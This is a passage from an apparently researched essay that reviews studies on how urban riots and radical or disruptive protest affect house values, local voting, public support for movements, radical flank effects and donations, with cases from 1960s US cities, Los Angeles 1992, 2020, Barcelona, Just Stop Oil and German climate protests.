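Collins and Margo's data cover 752 riots between 1964 and 1971, which killed 228 people. Most of the riots were small, and nobody died in 91 per cent of them. To measure severity, they added up each riot's share of all the deaths, injuries, arrests, fires and days of rioting over the period. The Detroit riot of 1967 killed 43 people, for example, so deaths alone contributed 43 ÷ 228, or 0.19, to its score of 0.44. They then sorted 104 large cities into 43 with little or no rioting, 46 with moderate riots and 15 with severe ones.

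House values rose in all three groups, but more slowly where riots had been worse. The table converts their main estimates into percentages. Each figure is the shortfall compared with cities that had little or no rioting, after controlling for region, population and the black share of the population:

| Homes | Riots | By 1970 | By 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-owned | Moderate | −6% | −10% |
| Black-owned | Severe | −14% | −18% |
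| All | Moderate | −4% | −7% |
| All | Severe | −9% | −8% |

The losses on black-owned homes are all statistically significant. The figures for all homes are less certain, and two of them (moderate riots by 1970, severe riots by 1980) could be due to chance. Averaging over black homeowners in all the cities, Collins and Margo put the value of the typical home at $13,700 in 1970 and estimate that it would have been about $15,200 without the riots.

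There is decent evidence that the cities where riots broke out were not already declining. House values had grown at similar rates in all three groups during the 1950s, and sociologists found that little besides a city's region and the size of its black population helped predict how severe its riots would be. Small accidents mattered a great deal. Detroit's riot began with a police raid on an after-hours drinking club, and Newark's with the arrest of a taxi driver. Controlling for crime, segregation, manufacturing jobs and earlier house prices reduced the estimated loss in value of black-owned homes after severe riots, but only to about 10 per cent by 1970 and 13 per cent by 1980.

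Collins and Margo also estimated losses using two instruments, rainfall in April 1968, which Wasow later used too, and whether a professional manager or a mayor ran the city. The estimated losses were more than twice as large as in the direct comparison, but they deserve less weight because the two instruments together scored only 5.5 on the usual test of strength, where 10 is the conventional minimum. The choice between a manager and a mayor could also affect house prices for reasons unrelated to riots, and Collins and Margo call their interpretation of it speculative.

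Damage within cities was concentrated near the riots. In Cleveland, the area of the 1966 Hough riot had gained residents in the 1950s while the rest of the city lost them. Between 1960 and 1980 the area's population fell from 71,575 to 25,330. House values there fell by about 21 per cent relative to the rest of Cleveland over the same period, after accounting for earlier price trends and the black share of each neighbourhood. The same comparison in Newark shows a relative fall of about 11 per cent. Across five cities with severe riots, the riot areas lost 28 per cent of their population over those decades, compared with 2 per cent in other neighbourhoods.

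The riots destroyed relatively few homes, so fires cannot explain losses on that scale. Collins and Margo think people came to see the areas as unsafe. Small shops were also more likely to close and insurance cost more, which gave residents further reasons to leave. In related work, the two economists found evidence that riots reduced black incomes as well. The harm fell on black residents largely because of where they lived. In Newark, 77 per cent of the black population in 1960 lived in what became the riot area.

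Lower prices help buyers, and the black homeownership rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points more in the cities with moderate or severe riots. But for families who already owned a house, it was often most of their wealth. Collins and Margo add that segregation, white flight and urban decay began before the riots, so the riots probably sped up a decline that many of these neighbourhoods faced anyway.

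### Ballots after the Los Angeles riot

On 29 April 1992 a jury with no black members acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a black motorist. The riot that followed in Los Angeles left 54 people dead and caused damage estimated at more than $1 billion. The last federal troops left on 27 May, and a week later California's primary ballot included a measure to borrow money for public schools.

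Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) used this timing in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*. The election had not been scheduled in response to the riot, and the ballots of June 1990 and June 1992 were unusually easy to compare because each had one measure to fund public schools and one to fund universities. Black children made up a large part of enrolment in schools near the riot, and proposals for preventing riots often included public schooling, whereas university funding had little to do with either.

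The study therefore subtracts the change in support for universities from the change in support for schools. Suppose half of a precinct's voters backed each measure in 1990, and in 1992 48 per cent backed the schools measure and 43 per cent the universities measure. Support fell by 2 points for schools and 7 for universities, which counts as a shift of 5 points *towards* schools. This method removes any general change in willingness to spend on education, but the result can be positive even if support for schools fell.

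Across 1,676 precincts in the Los Angeles basin, within about 30 kilometres of where the riot began, the shift was 4.9 points, with a 95 per cent range of 3.7 to 6.1. It was an estimated 7.3 points among black voters and 2.8 among white voters. Because ballots are secret, these two estimates are statistical inferences from each precinct's racial make-up.

The main evidence that the riot was responsible is that the shift was largest near the intersection of Florence and Normandie Avenues, where the riot started, and shrank with distance. Television had shown the beating and the verdict to the whole state, but only some voters lived near the violence. When Enos and colleagues instead measured distance from neighbourhoods outside the riot area with many black voters, the pattern was on average only half as strong. San Diego, San Francisco and Alameda counties had no comparable shift.

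Much of the change seems to have come from new voters. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people in the basin registered to vote, compared with 5,579 the week before. Some of them would have registered anyway, because the riot interrupted the last days before the registration deadline, which officials then extended. But 45 per cent of the final month's registrations came in the last five weekdays, against 31 per cent before the comparable 2004 primary. The new registrants were more likely to be black, to live near the riot and to register as Democrats. Those whom the researchers could find in the 2005 records voted about as regularly as people who had registered just before the riot.

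Changes of opinion seem to have mattered less, at least among black residents. A survey was already under way when the riot broke out, and black respondents' support for education spending was about the same before and after. Some white voters may have changed their views, but too few white people answered the survey for a useful comparison.

This is good evidence that the riot changed votes on schools, but it is hard to know which part of the experience changed them. Enos and colleagues call the riot a "bundled treatment" because residents experienced the violence, the troops, the local anger at the verdict and the politicians' response together. They also had too few earlier elections to check whether the two kinds of school vote had been moving in parallel before the riot. The study covers only one riot in one city, over a grievance that most Americans had watched on videotape.

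*How Urban Riots Influence Political Behavior*, a study of the 2011 London riots, points out that support for one measure also need not carry over to candidates. In 1993 Los Angeles elected its first Republican mayor in more than thirty years, Richard Riordan, who had promised to add thousands of police officers. In London, by contrast, people who lived near the riots or near rioters' homes turned out at higher rates in the 2012 mayoral election and gave less support to the Conservative incumbent.

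### The protests of 2020

The protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 were mostly peaceful, but there was serious violence in some cities. In *Protest movements involving limited violence can sometimes be effective*, Shuman, Hasan-Aslih and colleagues (2022) asked whether the violence helped or hurt the wider movement. They matched the locations of that summer's protests with surveys of people living nearby to compare places with only nonviolent protest and places that also had some violence.

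Among conservatives in relatively liberal areas, support for the movement's main policy goals, which centred on police reform, was higher where protests had included some violence. Their prejudice against black people was no lower. This makes sense if these conservatives wanted the disruption to end and were willing to accept reform to end it, much as Luders's shopkeepers served black customers without changing their opinions. But the finding concerns one subgroup, and places with violent protests differ from other places in ways that surveys only partly capture. It also concerns small amounts of violence within a very large peaceful movement, so it can't be generalised to a riot like the one in Los Angeles.

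Sympathy for reform did not produce smaller police budgets. *The Effect of the 2020 Black Lives Matter Protests on Police Budgets* (Ebbinghaus, Bailey and Rubel, 2024) found no general cut in cities that had protests, and in cities with many Republican voters, protest was associated with higher police spending. In Minneapolis, about 56 per cent of voters in November 2021 rejected a plan to replace the police department with a new public safety department. A nearby riot therefore does not guarantee that voters will back the change its participants wanted. Paying for schools was an easier request to make of voters than replacing their police department a year and a half after a riot.

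Police behaviour changed more than police budgets. *The George Floyd Effect* finds, from detailed records in Seattle, Austin, Philadelphia and Los Angeles, that officers' contact with civilians fell abruptly after the protests began and stayed lower. Whether residents benefited depends on which contacts stopped, because "contact" includes both pointless traffic stops and quick responses to burglaries. Comparing four cities before and after the protests also can't separate the effect of violence from the effects of peaceful marches and public scrutiny.

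The newest work on votes suggests that the apparent effect of protests depends on when it is measured. According to PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*, a study by Melios and a coauthor found that areas with protests first moved towards the Republicans and then, by the November 2020 election, towards the Democrats. If that is right, a poll taken in June would have been misleading about the effect on the November vote. The result combines peaceful and violent protests, so it doesn't show whether the violence helped.

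### Neighbours and distant voters

The Los Angeles result seems to conflict with Wasow's finding that counties near riots moved away from the Democrats. This is partly because the studies define "near" differently. Wasow counted everyone within 100 miles, while Enos and colleagues looked at voters within about 30 kilometres, so Wasow's radius covers nearly thirty times as much ground. Most of Wasow's nearby voters probably followed the riots on the news, and he restricted many of his comparisons to counties that were at least 90 per cent white.

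Voters may even have moved in opposite directions within Los Angeles County. The basin shifted 4.9 points towards schools, but the whole county shifted only 0.3. If half the county's voters lived in the basin, the other half must have moved about 4 points the other way. The true split was probably not exactly half, and the two averages may weight voters differently, but the figures suggest a backlash outside the basin.

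People who live near a riot have different information and interests from people who live far away. Neighbours are more likely to share the rioters' race and grievances, and to know which complaints about the police or schools are true. They would also be harmed by another riot, so even unsympathetic residents have a reason to pay for something that might prevent one. People fifty miles away mostly just see the fires on television. *Do political protests mobilize voters?* notes that the looting after the 2020 protests allowed conservative commentators to argue that Democratic government would make riots normal. That claim is easier to believe for people who never visit the city where the looting happened.

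Distance is only part of the explanation, because even in national surveys after the 1992 riot, 51 per cent of respondents wanted more emphasis on social services, while 37 per cent wanted more on law and order. Enos and colleagues suggest that a single riot may arouse sympathy while a long series of riots provokes a backlash. Button describes federal money moving from poverty programmes towards law enforcement, which fits that idea, though the change of president in 1969 would have caused some of that shift anyway.

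Even if a riot wins over nearby voters, the rest of the state may outvote them. Suppose a riot moves the nearest 10 per cent of a state's voters 5 points towards a reform and moves everyone else 1 point against it. The nearby voters add 0.5 points to statewide support and the others subtract 0.9, so support falls by 0.4 points. A city council or school district might then approve the reform while the state rejects it, and much of the money for schools and welfare in the United States comes from state or federal government.

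## Experiments on public reactions to radical tactics

People who live far from a riot mostly learn about it from the news, and psychologists can imitate this in an online survey. They write several versions of a short article, or *vignette*, about a protest, changing only what the protesters do. Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, then says how much they support the protesters, how far they identify with them (whether they feel similar to them, for example) and whether they would join a protest or donate.

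Psychologists usually report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If an article about peaceful protest produces more support than one about violent protest, with a *d* of 0.5, a random reader of the first will report more support than a random reader of the second about 64 per cent of the time. With a *d* of 0.14, the figure is 54 per cent, and with no effect it is 50 per cent.

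### Support for the group that acts

After white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters clashed in Charlottesville, Virginia, and Berkeley, California, in August 2017, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg wrote four articles loosely based on the events. According to Stanford News' *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* (2018), they recruited 800 people online and showed each person one article. In one version both sides were peaceful, and in the others the white nationalists, the anti-racists or both were violent. One article described a counter-protester punching and kicking a man who lay on the ground shielding his face.

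When only the anti-racists were violent, participants thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, and viewed the white nationalists more favourably. Violence by the white nationalists did not reduce their own support, because participants already considered them extremely unreasonable, nor did it raise overall support for the anti-racists. A movement with a good reputation therefore seems to lose more support through violence than one with a terrible reputation. Part of this difference may come from the rating scale, since a group rated near the bottom can't fall much further.

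In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) studied "extreme" protest, meaning behaviour that people perceive as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Their six experiments covered causes on the left and the right, including animal rights, Black Lives Matter and opposition to abortion. The extreme tactics included inflammatory rhetoric, blocking traffic and vandalism. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020).

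In all six experiments, participants gave less support to movements that used the more extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. This is the more worrying result for activists, because a movement can do without popularity if people still support its cause. Participants' earlier views made little difference to the effect, so extreme protest put off sympathisers too. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme protests against Donald Trump made participants more willing to support him.

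Feinberg and colleagues propose that extreme tactics reduce support for protesters because people see the tactics as immoral, feel less emotional connection to the protesters, and so identify with them less. The dilemma in the paper's title is that the same tactics are good at getting attention and putting pressure on institutions.

### Support for its moderate neighbours

Most movements contain several groups, and a protest that reduces support for one of them might increase support for another. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people in total. Every participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either radical or moderate tactics and, independently, either a radical or a moderate agenda. The second group was moderate, and its description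 never changed.

The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, was about the animal rights movement. A group with a moderate agenda wanted better conditions on factory farms, while one with a radical agenda wanted people to stop using animals altogether. Moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. Radical tactics included blocking traffic, keeping people out of meat producers' offices, and throwing blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and some activists advocated violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, was about the climate movement, and the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

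Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both gains are small (*d* of about 0.14). In the second experiment, people also said they were more willing to act for the moderate group, for instance by signing its petition. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

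A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want. Another possible reason is that the descriptions of agendas differed less than the descriptions of tactics, and a more extreme agenda might have had more effect. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics scored 46 points higher than the moderate ones on a scale of how radical they seemed, while the two agendas were only 26 points apart.

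The 2020 and 2022 results are compatible because they mostly measure support for different groups. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Whether that gain is worth the loss to a movement depends on which of its groups needs public support. A group that lobbies legislators and collects signatures can use the extra support, while one that blocks gates may be able to do without public support.

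The two papers' findings on support for the cause are harder to reconcile. Extreme protest reduced support in five of the 2020 paper's six experiments, but in the 2022 paper radical tactics had no detectable effect on people's wider views about animal rights or climate policy. One plausible reason is that everyone in the later experiments also read about a moderate group, which reminded them that supporting the cause doesn't mean supporting stone-throwing. If so, radical tactics may do more harm to a cause that has no well-known moderates.

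### Contrast and guilt by association

Psychologists have long known that an extreme example can change how people judge the next thing they see. The next thing may look milder by comparison (a *contrast effect*) or more like the extreme example (an *assimilation effect*). For a moderate protest group, assimilation amounts to guilt by association. A positive radical flank effect occurs only if contrast outweighs assimilation.

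Simpson and colleagues tested for contrast by asking participants how radical the moderate group seemed. In the climate experiment, participants rated the moderate group's tactics 19.1 out of 100 for radicalism when the other group was peaceful and 14.9 when the other group threw stones, although the moderate group was described the same way in both cases. They also identified more with the moderates when the other group threw stones (59.0, compared with 53.8). The researchers used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through proposed intermediate steps. The results were consistent with a sequence in which a radical group makes moderates look less radical, which leads people to identify with the moderates more and so support them more.

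This is reasonable evidence for contrast, but the sequence is less certain. The experimenters randomly assigned the other group's tactics but only measured the later steps, so supporting the moderates may have led people to identify with them, rather than the reverse. Participants also thought that *other people* would support the moderates more, which may have influenced their own answers. After the researchers accounted for that belief in the climate experiment, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. Some assimilation therefore seems to have occurred too, but contrast outweighed it.

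The researchers also acknowledge that the design made it easy to contrast the two groups. Participants read about both within minutes, with clear descriptions of who did what. Someone who sees a burning truck on the news and hears from a moderate group three weeks later may remember only that both were climate activists. The vignettes also didn't show opponents of the movement blurring the difference or moderate groups stressing it, though both have good reason to do so.

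### A second laboratory and a failed replication

For *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two similar experiments without having seen the 2022 results. Their participants read about two peaceful groups, two violent groups, or a peaceful main group with a violent flank. This let them study support for the radicals as well as the moderates, by comparing a violent group paired with a peaceful one to the same group paired with another violent one. They measured support by asking about participants' intentions, such as joining a protest or giving money.

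The first experiment had 485 British participants and concerned a fictional university that was cutting back on environmentally friendly food. The violent group harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group was 4.12 out of 7 when it was presented alongside the violent group and 3.36 when it was presented alongside another peaceful group (*d* = 0.50). The comparison did not significantly reduce support for the violent group.

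In the second experiment, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking in Utah, in which the violent flank rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed equipment at a construction site. This time the moderates' gain was small and not statistically significant, while the radicals clearly had less support when presented beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one (*d* = 0.54). People more sympathetic to environmentalism reacted more strongly to the radicals' tactics. Among them, the moderates gained about half a point, though the difference between sympathetic and resistant participants on this measure could be due to chance.

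Dasch and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed because a shared past makes it harder for moderates to benefit from the contrast with radicals. The fracking article said that the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, while the university article mentioned no shared history. This explanation is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in country, issue and the severity of the violence.

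Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the university experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no effect on support for the moderates. The main results from the two laboratories and the replication are:

| Experiment | Movement | People compared | Moderates' gain in support (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, first | Animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, second | Climate | 1,656 | 0.14 |
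| Dasch and colleagues, first | University catering | 319 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, second | Fracking | 305 | 0.16 |
| Kane | University catering | 127 | 0.03 |

The replication does little to rule out a small effect. Kane chose a sample size that would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.50. If the true effect is 0.14, a sample of 127 would detect it only about one time in eight. The 95 per cent range is roughly −0.3 to 0.4, which counts against the large British effect but fits the smaller ones well. Kane also notes that most participants ticked only one of the two correct answers on each comprehension question, so some may not have read closely.

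Weighting the five results by sample size gives an average of about 0.17. A radical flank probably helps moderates a little under these conditions, and the 0.50 is probably too high.

### Violence, rule-breaking and the law

*Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 results covering 4,598 people. Nonviolent movements got modestly more support than violent ones, with an average *d* of 0.25. The true difference would be smaller if journals had tended to reject studies that found no difference.

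Compared with a control group, nonviolent protest raised support by 0.17, though this just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.09). Violent protest lowered it by only 0.03. So the gap between the two may come mainly from peaceful protest gaining support rather than violent protest losing it. Most experiments can't show this because they compare peaceful protest only with violent protest, without a control group.

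Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries, in which nonviolent tactics drew much more support than violent ones. People preferred nonviolence mainly because they thought it was morally better, and less because they expected it to work.

Those moral judgements still depend on what a movement has already tried. In *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, Orazani, Wohl and Leidner ran four experiments with about 450 to 470 people each. In the first three, which used invented movements in Bhutan and the United Kingdom, participants were more willing to support violence if the movement had turned to it after nonviolence failed. Many people may regard violence as a last resort. Articles that introduce an unknown group and its violence together may therefore produce a harsher reaction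 than a movement with a long peaceful record would get.

None of these experiments varies legality on its own. The radical tactics in the two flank papers include injuries, arson, property damage and threats, so a loss of support could be a reaction to any of them. The studies also classify tactics differently. Orazani and colleagues define violence as intentional physical harm to an opponent, and count roadblocks and peaceful occupations of government buildings as nonviolent, along with voting and signing petitions. *The activist's dilemma* classifies blocking a highway as extreme, so the same roadblock would count in favour of nonviolence in one study and against extreme protest in the other. *The activist's dilemma* also classifies inflammatory rhetoric as extreme, though it is usually legal in the United States.

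The closest evidence on nonviolent lawbreaking comes from Shuman, Saguy and colleagues (2021), who studied what psychologists call nonnormative nonviolent action, protest that harms nobody but breaks the rules people expect protesters to follow. This includes civil disobedience, but also protest that breaks a social rule without breaking a law. According to a summary by Dasch and colleagues, such protest was especially effective at increasing support for a movement's political goals among people who resisted change, but it did not have this effect on sympathisers.

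This seems to conflict with *The activist's dilemma*, which found that disruptive protest put people off regardless of their prior views. The tactics may explain some of the difference, since that paper mixes disruption with vandalism. People may also agree to a demand without liking the protesters more, as some conservatives who lived near violent protests in 2020 seem to have done. Sympathisers already agree with the demand, so disruption can do little to increase their support for it but can still annoy them.

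The distinction between violence and lawbreaking is important for an assistant that helps only with lawful action. If the public objects mainly to harm, refusing to help with a harmless sit-in saves the organisers little or no public support, while refusing to help with a riot may save them a lot. If people also object to lawbreaking itself, the case for staying within the law is stronger. A useful experiment would describe the same quiet march twice, once with a permit and once under a ban, and then do the same for a sit-in.

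### From a short article to a real campaign

Every participant in a vignette experiment reads about the protest, but most real protests go unnoticed. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the design therefore removes one of the main advantages of radical tactics, that far more people hear about them. He argues that a radical protest can affect each viewer less and still have a larger effect overall.

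His argument depends on whether a disruptive protest raises or lowers support among the people who hear about it. Suppose a march raises support for the movement by 2 points among the 1 per cent of the public who hear about it, which adds 0.02 points nationally. If a roadblock reaches 40 per cent of the public and raises support among them by half a point, it adds 0.2 points. If it lowers their support by half a point, the movement loses 0.2 points. An experiment that compares only the roadblock with the march would find lower support after the roadblock in both cases.

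The near-zero result for violence in the meta-analysis suggests that even violent protest may have almost no average effect on viewers. The total effect would then be small even with a large audience, although those people may now think about an issue they used to ignore. Polls taken around real campaigns, such as Just Stop Oil's, can capture some of this because they include people who never noticed the protest.

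An experiment built on one short article doesn't show whether people get angrier, get used to it or gradually accept that the protesters have a point when a campaign blocks roads for months. The experimenter also chooses how the article frames the protest, whereas real coverage of a single sit-in can use the language of rights or of disorder. Police violence can also change people's sympathies, but most of these articles don't mention the police.

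Participants in these experiments read about a disruption, such as a roadblock, without experiencing it. The experiments may therefore understate how much disruption annoys the people it affects, and they don't measure the pressure it puts on those people to settle. The shopkeepers Luders studied could give in to the students without liking them. In that kind of dispute, a fall in public support matters only if it lets the target hold out for longer.

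Public opinion matters more when the target is a legislature, but passing a law takes much more than a change of a few points on a support scale. Participants who say in an online survey that they would sign a petition or attend a march may not do so. Moderate leaders would also have to turn any extra sympathy into votes or bargaining power, while the radicals' tactics might give opponents an excuse to refuse to talk to either group.

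## Donations and opinion polls around real radical groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines used the financial accounts of American civil rights organisations to study how radicals affect moderates. In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, he named this the radical flank effect and measured it by how much money outsiders gave the moderates.

### Who paid for the civil rights movement

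Many people believed that black radicals had damaged the civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash. Haines reasoned that if radicals did harm, the moderates' outside income should have fallen as the radicals became prominent, and if they helped, it should have risen. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, describes how he tested this. He counted money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, social clubs and government between 1952 and 1970, for seven organisations that he ranked from moderate to radical:

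1. National Urban League
2. NAACP
3. Legal Defense and Educational Fund
4. Southern Regional Council
5. Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), led by King
6. CORE
7. Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which grew out of the 1960 sit-ins

The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, SNCC and CORE took in less. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money, because white donors who had once thought the NAACP radical now preferred it to the alternatives.

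Morgan points out that 46 per cent of the income figures are estimates or missing. A rise this large probably happened, but the gaps make its timing uncertain, and Haines's argument depends on the timing. The moderates' income also started rising three years before the sit-ins and SNCC's founding. If radicals caused the early increase, they must have been people like King and the Montgomery boycotters.

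Donors may have had other reasons to give more. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* cites Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, who found that philanthropic giving to social movements had been growing steadily since the early 1950s. News of sit-ins and police attacks on peaceful marchers could also have won sympathy for the whole movement, without making any group look moderate by comparison. That would explain why CORE and SNCC also raised far more money in the early 1960s. From 1962, the Kennedy administration also encouraged foundations to pay for voter registration through the Southern Regional Council. This last explanation partly supports Haines, since officials hoped registration work would draw activists away from more confrontational protest.

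After 1965, some donors may have switched groups. Someone who moved $100 a year from SNCC to the Urban League would have raised the moderates' income without raising the movement's total income.

Money may also change the group that receives it. *The Price of Civil Rights* argues that an earlier, substantial shift in the NAACP's agenda is best understood by looking at its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. If white donors in the 1960s paid moderates partly to stay moderate, some of the increase in donations that Haines counted as help would be closer to what Gamson called co-optation.

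Haines also credited radicals with the civil rights and anti-poverty laws of 1964 and 1965, which met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. According to Morgan, Haines had in mind groups such as the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, although neither is among the seven groups whose income Haines studied. The Panthers can't have influenced those laws, because Huey Newton and Bobby Seale didn't found the party until October 1966.

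In this work, "radical" also doesn't mean "illegal". The Panthers' early armed patrols were legal until California changed its gun law in 1967, while the lunch-counter sit-ins broke the law.

### Just Stop Oil on the M25

Just Stop Oil was a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects. From 7 to 11 November 2022, its supporters blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it, often only one or two to a gantry. The protest was illegal but nonviolent, and it disrupted a great many journeys.

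Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew the dates in advance. It had the polling company YouGov question 1,741 people on 4 November, and 1,415 of them answered again between 14 and 21 November. The researchers wanted to know whether the blockade changed opinions of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden published the study in a journal in 2024. The averages in the group's own earlier write-up were:

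| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

All four increases are statistically significant. The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

These figures don't show what would have happened without the blockade. The UN climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and was in the news throughout. There was also no unexposed control group, since 87 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil before the blockade began. The researchers therefore compared respondents with one another, and found that those whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most also warmed most to Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09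 points more support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points more identification with it.

This link is too weak to explain most of the rise in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and 0.21 × 0.09 is about 0.02, which is a third of the 0.06-point rise. The other two-thirds would have occurred even among people whose awareness stayed the same. If the same proportion applies to the 2.6-point rise in the share of supporters, Just Stop Oil accounts for less than 1 point of it.

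Even that third may have another cause. People who followed the news more closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the COP27 climate conference. Social Change Lab replies that if COP27 were responsible, awareness of Just Stop Oil should have been associated with support for climate policies, but it was associated only with support for Friends of the Earth. This is reasonable, but the survey itself may have created some of the effect by describing the two groups back to back. People's reports of their own awareness are also unreliable. One of the researchers disclosed that about 60 per cent of respondents claimed to have heard of an organisation invented for the survey.

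The blockade seems to have done little for the cause. Support for climate policies rose, but its link with awareness of Just Stop Oil was slightly negative and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Greater awareness also didn't make people more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab did find greater willingness to act after Just Stop Oil's campaign of April 2022, when more people blockaded oil depots and the public suffered less disruption. The choice of target may explain the difference, but many people also first heard of the group that April.

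### A riot in Barcelona

Muñoz and Anduiza (2019), in *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd*, studied a movement whose supporters turned to violence. The 15-M movement, or the *indignados*, had occupied Spain's main squares in May 2011 to protest against austerity and the political system, and had been almost entirely peaceful. One of its local groups in Barcelona met in a former bank that squatters had turned into a social centre. Police evicted the squatters on 23 May 2016. Protesters then built burning barricades, destroyed property and fought the police, and dozens of people on both sides were hurt.

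A survey of 1,500 residents that asked about 15-M happened to be under way when the riots broke out. Support for 15-M was 65 per cent among people interviewed before the riots and 55 per cent among those interviewed afterwards. After the researchers controlled for age, past vote, district and how hard people were to reach, the fall was about 12 points. Support for unrelated movements didn't fall, so people hadn't simply turned against protest in general.

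Support for 15-M fell least, by 7 points, among voters for the parties closest to the movement. Support fell by about 16 points among centre-left voters and among people who had not voted for any party, two groups the movement might have hoped to win over.

The fall took several days to appear, and comparisons limited to the two days on either side of the outbreak showed no drop. Muñoz and Anduiza acknowledge that they measured the effect of the whole episode, including the eviction, the police response and what politicians said about it. The survey also ended too soon to show whether support recovered.

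The Barcelona and M25 results are compatible because the first concerns support for a whole movement and the second concerns support for a separate moderate group. Friends of the Earth has its own name and spokespeople, so a driver stuck on the M25 could blame Just Stop Oil alone. The moderates in 15-M had no such separation from the rioters. Violence may also matter. Chamberlain and Madsen reviewed radical flank research in a 2025 paper, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, and found that radicals could help or hurt moderates, but that harm seemed more likely when the radicals were violent. Because the Barcelona and M25 cases differ in both separation and violence, comparing them can't show which factor explains the different results.

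### Climate protests in Germany and Britain

German researchers have compared lawful and unlawful climate protest more directly. In *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, Brehm and Gruhl (2024) used 24,535 responses from 2016 to 2020 to a household survey that runs all year. They compared people interviewed in the two weeks before a protest that made the national evening news with people interviewed in the two weeks after.

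The share of people who were at all concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. That is a fair-sized change in a country where 81 per cent were already concerned in 2015, and there were still signs of it a month later. Concern rose by 1.0 points after the school strikes organised by Fridays for Future and by 1.6 points after protests by Ende Gelände, which blocks coal mines, and Extinction Rebellion, but the difference could be due to chance. No group of respondents, including people on the right, became significantly less concerned.

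The study counts 13 protests as civil disobedience, but its own list describes three of them simply as demonstrations and a fourth as a climate camp. One of the demonstrations, at Hambach forest in October 2018, went ahead legally after a court lifted a police ban. The result is decent evidence that confrontational groups didn't make people less worried about the climate, but weaker evidence about the effect of breaking the law.

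It also stops before the protests of the Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to German roads and sprayed buildings with orange paint. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, compared people in cities where the group had just protested with people in cities where it hadn't. He found no significant effect on support for the Green Party or worry about the climate. But only 29 protests in 2022 suited the analysis, and the 95 per cent range for Green support runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 7. His design would also miss any effect of national news, which reached both sets of cities.

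Streyczek's more useful finding may be that Green support and environmental concern rose a day or two *before* the protests. He suspects that some other news story influenced both the public and the activists. Such a story could also inflate the apparent effect of protest in any study that only compares people before and after a protest, including the M25 panel.

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. In *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (2024), Kenward and Brick found that environmental concern rose across the country during the blockade. Opinion about activism became slightly more divided, but overall support didn't fall. They also ran an experiment with real news reports. A BBC report and the group's own video raised support for activism,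 while a *Daily Mail* article lowered it. Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data collection and Kenward took part in the blockade, though he and Brick registered their main analyses in advance.

The newest British evidence comes from an experiment that used 100 randomly chosen news articles about disruptive environmental protests, most of them by Just Stop Oil. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports the preliminary results. The 2,573 people who read one of the articles were 3 percentage points more likely to support climate policies than the 649 who read none, from a base of 47 per cent. They were also 5 points less likely to call themselves environmentalists. Reading an article didn't change people's concern about climate change.

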